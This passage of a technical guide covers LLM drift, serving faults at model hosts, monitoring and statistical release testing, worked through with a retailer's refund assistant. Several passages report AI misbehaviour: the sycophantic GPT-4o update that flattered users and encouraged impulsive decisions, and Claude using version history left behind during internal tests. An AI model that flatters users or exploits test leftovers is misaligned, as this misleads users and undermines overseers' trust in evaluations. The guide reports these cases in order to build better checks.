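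The programming result does not show that GPT-4 got worse, though many readers concluded that it did. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which a chat window uses to display code but which stop the code from running. With the extra text removed, Chen and colleagues found that the score was 52% for the March version and 70% for the June version. The model was writing better code, yet any product that ran its output directly would have broken. The refund assistant could fail the same way if the model began to write "Decision: approved" where the harness expects only "approved".

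The result on prime numbers is harder to interpret. The first version of the study tested only primes, so a critical reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The critics concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the usual answer had changed.

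Chen and colleagues later added their own composite numbers, and the March version recognised about 70% of them. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. The critics excluded numbers with a factor below 30, but about four in five composites in Chen and colleagues' range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and so easy to spot. The June version still called almost every number composite, which gives about 50% accuracy on a test that is half primes.

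Regardless of what the March version could do, the June version no longer worked through the problem step by step, even though the prompt asked it to. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The critics distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, but they accept that a change in either can harm users in much the same way, because prompts that used to work may stop working.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied without any update. On survey questions, the June version of GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion from the March version 27% of the time. Two runs of the March version disagreed 2.8% of the time, and two runs of the June version disagreed 7.0% of the time, so randomness explains only a small part of the change.

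### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why some of Claude's answers had got worse that summer. The company blamed faults in its serving systems, which customers could not have avoided by pinning a model snapshot.

| Fault | What users saw | Dates (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with the main fix on 4 September |
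| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models | Late August to 12 September |

The misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first.

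In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, so even greedy decoding could pick the wrong one. Its engineers added a workaround, which also unintentionally hid a deeper bug in the compiler. When they removed the workaround in August 2025, the deeper bug began to affect users, but only at certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

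Anthropic's checks before release include benchmarks, trials by engineers and early release to a small "canary" group. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the evaluations were noisy. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Another reason may be that a fault affecting 0.8% of requests can lower the average success rate by at most 0.8 points, even if all those requests fail, and few tests can detect so small a change. Anthropic said it would build more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems.

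### The complaints about Claude Opus 4.6

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Some users suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to cut costs or free computing capacity for its unreleased Mythos model. Anthropic denied making any change to redirect computing resources to other projects.

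A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning made the program seem frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Most users kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
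- On 26 March, Claude Code began to clear the model's earlier reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug then cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude went on working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new line in the prompt limited most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, included one that showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

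The prompt change came too late to explain the complaints that Axios reported, since it took effect on the day Axios published. The other two changes fit the dates, so users were right that something had got worse, even though Anthropic's own use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic's account is consistent with its denial about computing capacity, but outsiders can't check the company's reasons, and less reasoning does use less computing power.

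These changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so a retailer whose own code called Opus 4.6 directly would have seen no difference. But a retailer that had built its assistant on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, could have been exposed to all three.

### An update that passed its user trials

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

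OpenAI's fixed test sets gave generally good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong. None of its release tests measured sycophancy.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI judged it partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on those ratings. If an update made the refund assistant more agreeable, customers' ratings would probably rise even as the assistant approved refunds long after the 30-day limit.

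### One open model at many hosting companies

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many companies host the same one and sell access to it. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) tested 19 services that offer OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 51.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 80.5% to 86.2% on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems.

Lower numerical precision seems to explain much of the gap. Six of the services used an 8-bit format or sold a faster version of the model, and they averaged 9.0 points below the 13 bf16 services on AIME and 5.5 points below on another mathematics set. AIME has only 30 problems, so a nine-point gap is about three problems, but the second set also showed a gap. Gao and colleagues also report that quick tests of general knowledge showed no difference, so a retailer that used such a test to compare hosts would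 miss the problem.

An agent also needs its host to handle tool calls correctly. In November 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, sent 4,000 test requests to each host in its *K2 Vendor Verifier* and checked whether the resulting tool calls followed the required format.

| Host | Valid tool calls, Kimi K2 0905 | Valid tool calls, Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's own service | 100% | 100% |
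| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A good result on one model did not guarantee a good result on another, even at the same host. At another host, Groq, every K2 0905 tool call had a valid format, but Groq's version often differed from Moonshot's in whether it called a tool. It scored 69.5% for matching Moonshot's choices, while repeated runs of Moonshot's own service averaged 84%. Moonshot competes with these hosts and so has an interest in the result, but it published its code and half of the test requests so that others can check.

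vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account, shows how the same weights can behave differently. Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls in this test on Moonshot's service but only 218 on vLLM, the open-source serving program. The main cause was that the prompt did not end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model carried on the conversation as plain text. After fixes to the prompt's format, vLLM reached 1,007 valid calls. Most of the remaining errors that the engineer examined were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service blocks such calls, but vLLM had no way to block them at the time.

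Hosts are not always at fault. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores users reported to wrong decoding settings, although further tests found widespread differences between hosts. A host's accuracy can also improve. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* cites an early comparison in which gpt-oss-120b scored 6.3 points lower on science questions on Amazon's service than on the best host, and notes that testers have since reported higher accuracy.

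Some resellers may not be serving the model they advertise. *KBF* (2026) audited eleven platforms that resell access to models and flagged 12 of 42 services as inconsistent with the advertised model, including seven of the ten that offered Claude Opus 4.6. The flags are statistical inferences, mostly from a single round of testing, but ten of the 12 involved the two most expensive models in the audit, where a substitution would save the most money.

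Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that hosts of open models also differ in how much text they accept and how they report errors. The retailer should therefore repeat its tests when it changes host, as it would when it changes model. If it uses a gateway that can switch hosts automatically, it should name the host in the settings.

### Running the same tasks on a schedule

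The retailer can detect changes by running a fixed set of tasks every day or week, with a frozen copy of the policy and order records. New kinds of customer can't affect the result, so a lower score means that something in the system or the grader has changed. Gao and colleagues run small sets against each service daily and a full suite weekly. The test requests should take the same route as customers' requests, because tests on a separate server would not have revealed Anthropic's misrouting.

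A fixed set is useful only if the team knows how small a change it can detect. To measure this, Kaplan began his October 2026 study of drift with a null test, in which he sampled the same model twice and compared the samples. Since nothing had changed, any difference had to be noise. He ran the test on 40 model configurations using questions about self-interest, and the 95% interval wrongly indicated a change in two of them, the 5% expected by chance. Two samples typically differed by about three points.

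He then ran positive controls, tests on a model he had deliberately changed. He trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The version trained only on harmful answers turned down chances to gain resources or access for itself 12 percentage points less often than the version trained on no harmful answers, and the method detected the change.

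With 30 questions, the method would usually detect a drift only if it was at least 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. Identical models on different servers also differed by up to three points. The method would probably miss a decline of one or two points.

Kaplan found that when three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the model's answers with reasoning on moved by only about one point, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights moved by 30 points. A cut in reasoning effort, like the one in Claude Code, could therefore expose a change that earlier tests had missed. The retailer should test at the effort it uses and at any lower setting it might switch to. Kaplan tested two small models and did not test provider updates, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

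The retailer can copy both checks. Running the unchanged assistant twice will show how much its scores move by chance. For a positive control, the team can shorten the refund period from 30 days to 25 in a test copy of the prompt and see whether the scheduled test raises an alarm.

### Grading a sample of live requests

A fixed set can't show that customers have started asking about something new, so staff or a model judge should also grade a random sample of live decisions. Suppose the assistant normally succeeds on 92% of requests and the retailer grades 200 a day. The standard error of one day's score is

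$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.08}{200}}=1.9\text{ points}$$

Over ten days the sample grows to 2,000 and the standard error falls to 0.6 points. A score of 89% on one day is unremarkable, but an average of 89% over ten days is five standard errors below normal.

The retailer needs a rule for when to investigate. An alarm set two standard errors below normal, at 88.2%, would go off by chance about once a month, and one set three below, at 86.2%, about once a year. The table shows how likely the 86.2% alarm is to catch a real drop. The last column assumes the drop has lasted ten days.

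| True drop in success rate | One day's sample | Ten-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1% | 10% |
| 3 points | 11% | 95% |
| 5 points | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 10 points | 94% | over 99.9% |

The daily score catches sudden failures, and the ten-day average catches smaller ones more slowly. With 10,000 requests a day, a three-point drop that lasts ten days produces about 3,000 extra failures, so the retailer may decide to pay for grading more requests. If a model judge does the grading, a change in the judge can also set off the alarm, so the retailer needs its stored set of labelled replies.

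Some measures need no grading, so a program can calculate them for every request. If the assistant usually approves 70% of 10,000 requests, the standard error of that share is under half a point, and a jump to 73% would stand out within a day. Staff could then check whether the assistant had become too agreeable or whether something else, such as a faulty batch of vases, had caused the rise. Programs can also count replies that the harness can't read, failed tool calls and characters from the wrong alphabet. Anthropic added a test for such characters to its release process after the 2025 faults.

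Averages can still hide a fault that affects few people. The retailer should break the figures down by host, model version, language and type of request, and look for customers whose requests fail repeatedly, which can happen when sticky routing keeps sending them to the same faulty host. Complaints help too, although Anthropic found the early ones hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. People can also think a model has declined when they have only noticed more of its limits, as critics of the GPT-4 study point out. A complaint is a good reason to rerun the fixed tasks to check for drift.

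### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged rollout, a new version handles a small share of live requests while the old one handles the rest. The retailer might start with 5% of its traffic, or 500 requests a day. Both versions run during the same season, with the same customers and payment service, so a difference between their results is more likely to come from the change.

A small rollout stage must run for several days to detect a modest drop in quality. If staff grade 200 decisions a day from each version, the standard error of the difference after one day is 1.9 × √2, or 2.7 points. A drop must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is 7.6 points after one day and 2.4 points after ten. The retailer can stop at once if the new version pays the wrong person, but it should not treat one day without problems as evidence that the version is as good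 as the old one. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic said it would use gradual rollouts and longer waiting periods, called soak periods, for any change that might make Claude less capable.

The new version can also run in shadow mode first, where it receives copies of live requests but sends no replies and makes no payments. This puts no customer at risk, but it tests only the next step in each conversation, because the customer is replying to the old version.

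The retailer can stage only the changes it controls. With an alias, the provider decides when the model changes, possibly for all of the retailer's requests at once. Pinning a snapshot lets the retailer test the update and release it in stages, but it must finish before the provider retires the old version. In 2023, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. The retailer should begin testing the replacement as soon as the provider announces a retirement date.

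The retailer also needs to be able to return quickly to the previous version of its refund assistant. It should keep the old prompt, settings and model version ready to use, and practise switching to them before it has to. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully withdraw the GPT-4o update, although a change to the system prompt the night before had already reduced much of the harm. While the refund assistant switches back, the harness can pass every request to staff.

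## How should a release test be designed when answers vary?

The retailer wants its assistant to write shorter replies, so a developer adds a line to the prompt asking for brief explanations. Such a line can do harm, as Anthropic found with Claude Code's 100-word limit. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that additions to a prompt improved some skills and worsened others. The affected skills included strict data formatting and the use of citations. The retailer therefore writes down a test plan before the first run, and tests the new prompt before using it with customers.

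| Step | Choice for the new prompt |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release it unless it makes decisions worse by more than three points |
| Tasks | 400 past requests, with another 400 in reserve |
| Runs | Four per task for each version, or 3,200 in all |
| Order | Random, spread over four sessions at different hours |
| Grading | Same graders, same rubric and same judge version for both prompts |
| Comparison | New minus old on each task, then the average |
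| Verdict | Pass, fail or collect more data |

### The largest acceptable loss

Because shorter replies are a benefit in themselves, the retailer only needs to know that decisions haven't become much worse, which means choosing the largest loss it would accept. At 10,000 requests a day, a loss of three percentage points means 300 extra failures. If a typical failure costs $2 of staff time, a three-point margin makes sense only if the shorter replies are worth at least $600 a day.

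A change meant to improve decisions needs a different rule, such as a gain that is clearly above zero.

The retailer has to choose the margin before it sees any results. Without a margin, a team tends to read "no significant difference" as "no harm", and a small, noisy test will almost always find no significant difference. In an experiment with no margin, *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) took an interval that included zero to mean only that no effect had been detected. In a later experiment, it set a range of two points either way and accepted two methods as equivalent only if the whole interval lay inside that range.

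Small losses can also add up. If five releases each lose two points and still pass, the assistant ends up ten points worse. The retailer should also compare each new version with one older version that it keeps fixed. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for a model that helps to train itself. A new version can't lose more than five points on the test set of any earlier release.

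### Tasks, runs and order

The retailer draws the 400 tasks from its private set, in the same proportions as its live traffic. The developer who wrote the new prompt hasn't seen them.

The best number of runs depends on how much of the variation comes from repeating a task, and that share can differ even between tests with the same average score. *New Report*, NIST's summary of its 2026 statistical guidance, describes a group of models that averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning puzzles. Their results varied more from run to run on questions about logical validity, and more from question to question on puzzles about small tables. The job site Indeed (2026) recommends three or five runs per input, with a small trial first if cost is a concern. Four runs also let the retailer estimate pass^4.

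In each session, the retailer runs every task once with each prompt, in random order. If it ran the old prompt on a quiet Sunday and the new one on a busy Monday, a difference in server load could look like a difference between prompts. Random order matters even more if the test might stop early. If the file lists the clear-cut refunds first, a test that stops halfway never reaches the hard ones. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, can shuffle tasks, but the user has to turn the option on.

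Every run also needs a fresh copy of the order records. Otherwise, the agent in the second run would see that the order had already been refunded and correctly refuse to refund it again. Data from earlier runs can also give an agent an unfair advantage, as Anthropic saw on some internal tests when Claude read the version history left behind.

### Grading and comparing

Programs check the payment records, and a model judge grades the explanations. Staff also label a sample of replies from each prompt to check the judge.

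Some runs will end without a grade, perhaps because the harness crashed. *The Frontier Must Grow* counts an attempt lost to a harness failure as unsolved for the version that produced it, and an unmeasured check as failed. This can penalise a good version for an outage, but it stops a team from quietly dropping inconvenient runs. Because the retailer mixes the two prompts within each session, an outage should affect both about equally.

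Across the 400 tasks, the average paired difference is −1 point, with a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% interval from −3.4 to +1.4.

### Pass, fail or collect more data

A single pass mark would be a poor test here because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in the measured difference of −1 point. The new prompt would fail if it had to score at least as well as the old one, and pass if it could score up to three points lower. The retailer instead bases its decision on the whole interval.

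| Verdict | Interval for new minus old |
|---|---|
| Pass | Entirely above −3 |
| Fail | Entirely below −3 |
| Collect more data | Includes −3 |

The interval includes −3, so the retailer has to collect more data. If it doubled the tasks to 800 and the difference stayed at −1, the standard error would fall to 0.85, the interval would run from −2.7 to +0.7, and the release would pass.

An interval from −2.6 to −0.4 would also pass, even though it would mean the new prompt is almost certainly worse. The retailer accepted a loss of that size when it set the margin, but whoever approves the release should know about it.

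*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the same three verdicts to compare one agent's success rate with a required minimum. In the paper's example, the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 runs and after 100, because the interval still extends below 85%. After 200 runs, the agent passes.

His rule for comparing two versions is looser. A new version passes if the test finds no significant drop and had enough power to detect one of the chosen size. At the usual 80% power, the retailer's first result would pass, and so would a measured drop of 1.9 points with an interval from −4.3 to +0.5. The interval rule is safer because it doesn't approve a version whose interval includes an unacceptable loss.

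A version that passes the release test is ready only for the first stage of a gradual rollout. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a new prompt and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. That is too short to reveal a modest drop in quality.

### Stopping early without more false results

Adding 400 tasks after seeing the first result raises the risk of a false pass, as any repeated check does. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials. Testers fix the number of checks in advance, and the method sets how strict each check must be to keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5%.

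With two planned looks, the interval has to extend 2.18 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. The first interval becomes −3.6 to +1.6, which is still inconclusive. If the difference stays at −1, the second becomes −2.8 to +0.8, and the new prompt still passes. If the second look is also inconclusive, the retailer keeps the old prompt.

The table shows how this plan would perform for different true effects of the new prompt, if the standard error stays the same. A fixed test of 800 tasks would always take 6,400 runs.

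| True change in success rate | Chance of a pass | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 4,400 |
| −1 point | 60% | 5,400 |
| −3 points | 2.5% | 6,300 |
| −6 points | Under 0.1% | 4,400 |

The plan saves the most testing when the new prompt is clearly fine or clearly bad. Arviv and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing 1,000 pairs of leading models that answer questions about images. Their method usually saved at least 60% of the questions when two models differed by more than two points, but typically needed the full set when they differed by less than 1.2 points. The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, but it could use up to 14,400 questions on a close pair.

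Other methods let the team check after every run whether it can stop testing. In the version that Bhardwaj adapts, the team chooses an acceptable success rate and an unacceptable one, for example 90% and 80%. Starting from zero, it subtracts 0.118 (the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.8) for each success and adds 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 0.2/0.1) for each failure. The assistant passes when the total reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches +2.89. These limits keep the risk of rejecting a 90% assistant near 5% and the risk of accepting an 80% one near 10%.

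Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. Bhardwaj reports averages of 52 runs for a good agent and 34 for a bad one, but his formulas give about 54 for both. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same risks of error needs about 100. Each run should use a new, randomly chosen task, since 20 successes on one easy refund don't show how the agent handles other tasks.

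*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute that plugs into Inspect. It stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the estimate is precise enough. In evaluations of about 200 items with ten runs each, it cut 59% to 84% of the runs for tasks graded right or wrong, and it changed scores by an average of 0.6 points across all its trials.

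The retailer would have to adapt the tool in two ways. First, it would need a more precise comparison. By default, the tool measures one version's score to within about 2.5 points either way. Comparing two such scores without pairing leaves an uncertainty of about 3.2 points in the difference, which is too much for a three-point margin. Second, the retailer should count failures instead of successes. The tool takes extra care when the success rate is below 1%, because its makers worry about missing a dangerous ability that rarely appears, but for the refund assistant the rare event is a failure.

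### Requirements that allow no failures

A test that must pass every time suits a rule that ordinary code enforces, such as the payment service's block on unapproved refunds above $100. The retailer can send the service a request for a $140 refund without approval. If the refund goes through even once, the release stops.

The assistant needs a separate test, because it may still try to make such a payment. The retailer could write 30 requests in which customers push for more than the limit and run each ten times, which adds 300 runs. It would then count the payments that went through, which must be zero, and the payments the assistant attempted, which it can compare with the number under the old prompt. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 1% even if the assistant attempted no such payments in 300 runs, so the block has to stay in place.

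The same standard is misleading for ordinary quality. Suppose the assistant succeeds in 99% of runs on each of 50 tasks. If the retailer runs each task once and requires a perfect score, the assistant will fail about 40% of the time, even when nobody has changed anything. The team will probably start ignoring the test, or delete the hard tasks until it passes.

### Tests that pass only sometimes

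Software engineers call a test flaky if it can pass or fail without any change to the code. Bhardwaj cites research attributing 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects to flaky tests. Engineers usually treat such a test as defective and rerun it until it passes.

That habit hides the assistant's failures. A task that succeeds in 30% of runs will pass at least once in three attempts 66% of the time, but a customer gets only one attempt. The retailer should keep the task in the test and record its success rate.

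A rerun is fair if something outside the assistant caused the failure, for example if the test copy of the order service was down. A program should decide this from the error log, without using the grade, and apply the same rule to both prompts.

Four runs are too few to judge a single task. Suppose each of 50 tasks succeeds 75% of the time with either prompt. By luck alone, about four of them will succeed in all four runs with the old prompt but in two or fewer with the new one. The retailer can run the ten worst-looking tasks another 20 times with each prompt, 400 runs in all. It can then judge those tasks only on the new runs, because it chose them for their poor first results.

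This check matters because an average can hide many changes. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of a Llama model on 2,000 exam questions, with ten runs of each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher. More than half the questions were too easy or too hard to show a change. Of the rest, the newer version did better on 34% and worse on 28%. A single run at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

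### What the published guidance recommends

| Guidance | Tasks | Runs per task | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 to 50 at first, more later | Several | Old abilities stay near 100% |
| Indeed | Not fixed | 3 or 5 | Interval around the average |
| Bhardwaj | 50 in his cost example | About 100 | Three verdicts for each task |
| Pilditch | About 200 in his trials | Up to 10 | Stop when precise enough |
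| Hsu and colleagues | Normal, difficult and forbidden cases | Set in the test plan | Minimum results set in advance |

The last row comes from *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026). They propose a standard record of what a bank's agent may do and how well tests support that claim.

The numbers of runs differ mainly because the tests measure different things. Indeed's test estimates one average over many inputs, so a few runs of each input are enough. Bhardwaj wants a verdict on every task, which takes about 100 runs per task. His 50 tasks need 5,000 runs per check, which cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per complex agent run. At $0.20 per refund run, the retailer's full 6,400 runs cost $1,280.

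Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes have large effects, and says that mature agents may need more. If the retailer's tasks vary as before, a test of 50 tasks with four runs each has a standard error of 3.4 points and reliably detects only drops of about ten points or more. This test needs just 400 runs, so the team could use it for every edit and save the full test for releases.

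The sources disagree most about how to combine scores. Anthropic suggests partial credit, because an agent that verifies the customer but fails to send the refund is better than one that fails at once. It also allows a weighted score over several graders. Hsu and colleagues reject a composite score, and under their scheme a system that fails a safety minimum can't be approved, however good its average is. The retailer can use partial credit to see where the assistant goes wrong, but a polite reply should never make up for a skipped identity check.

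Hsu and colleagues also want the number of runs fixed before testing, while sequential methods allow testing to stop depending on the results. Both approaches protect against stopping just because the numbers look good. A retailer gets the same protection if it sets in advance when it will check the results, what limits will end the test and the maximum number of runs.

Official guidance offers less help with a release decision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends grading every system identically and testing under conditions close to real use, but it does not cover how to interpret results or the special problems of agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is draft guidance on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks. Princeton University responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2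 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which gave the agency findings on the reliability of agents. NIST (2026) has since announced a broader framework that organisations can adapt to their own systems.

Evidence that release tests prevent bad releases is thin. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed one application through more than 20 internal releases in four weeks. The test caught invented features and unsupported claims that ordinary software tests had missed, and the team never had to withdraw a version it had approved. But even if the team had approved 20 versions, a true withdrawal rate of 14% would result in no withdrawals about one time in 20.

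### What the report should state

The software library that Chandrahas wrote sums up a comparison in one line. The retailer's line could read: "New prompt minus old: −1.0 point, interval −2.8 to +0.8, adjusted for two looks, 800 tasks, four runs each, margin three points: pass." Behind it, the full report should give:

- the decision, the margin and the stopping rule, with the date on which the team fixed them
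- the exact system, including the versions of the model, prompt, harness and tools, the settings and the refund policy
- where the tasks came from, how many share a source, and which ones the team removed and why
- the hours of the runs, how the team randomised their order, and how many runs it lost or repeated
- the graders, and how well they agreed with staff on replies from each version
- results for each type of request, and the number of tasks that improved and got worse
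- every forbidden action that the assistant attempted, and whether the controls blocked it
- known differences between the test and the live service, such as faster tools or cleaner data
- the changes that would make the result out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie advise retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model or tool changes.
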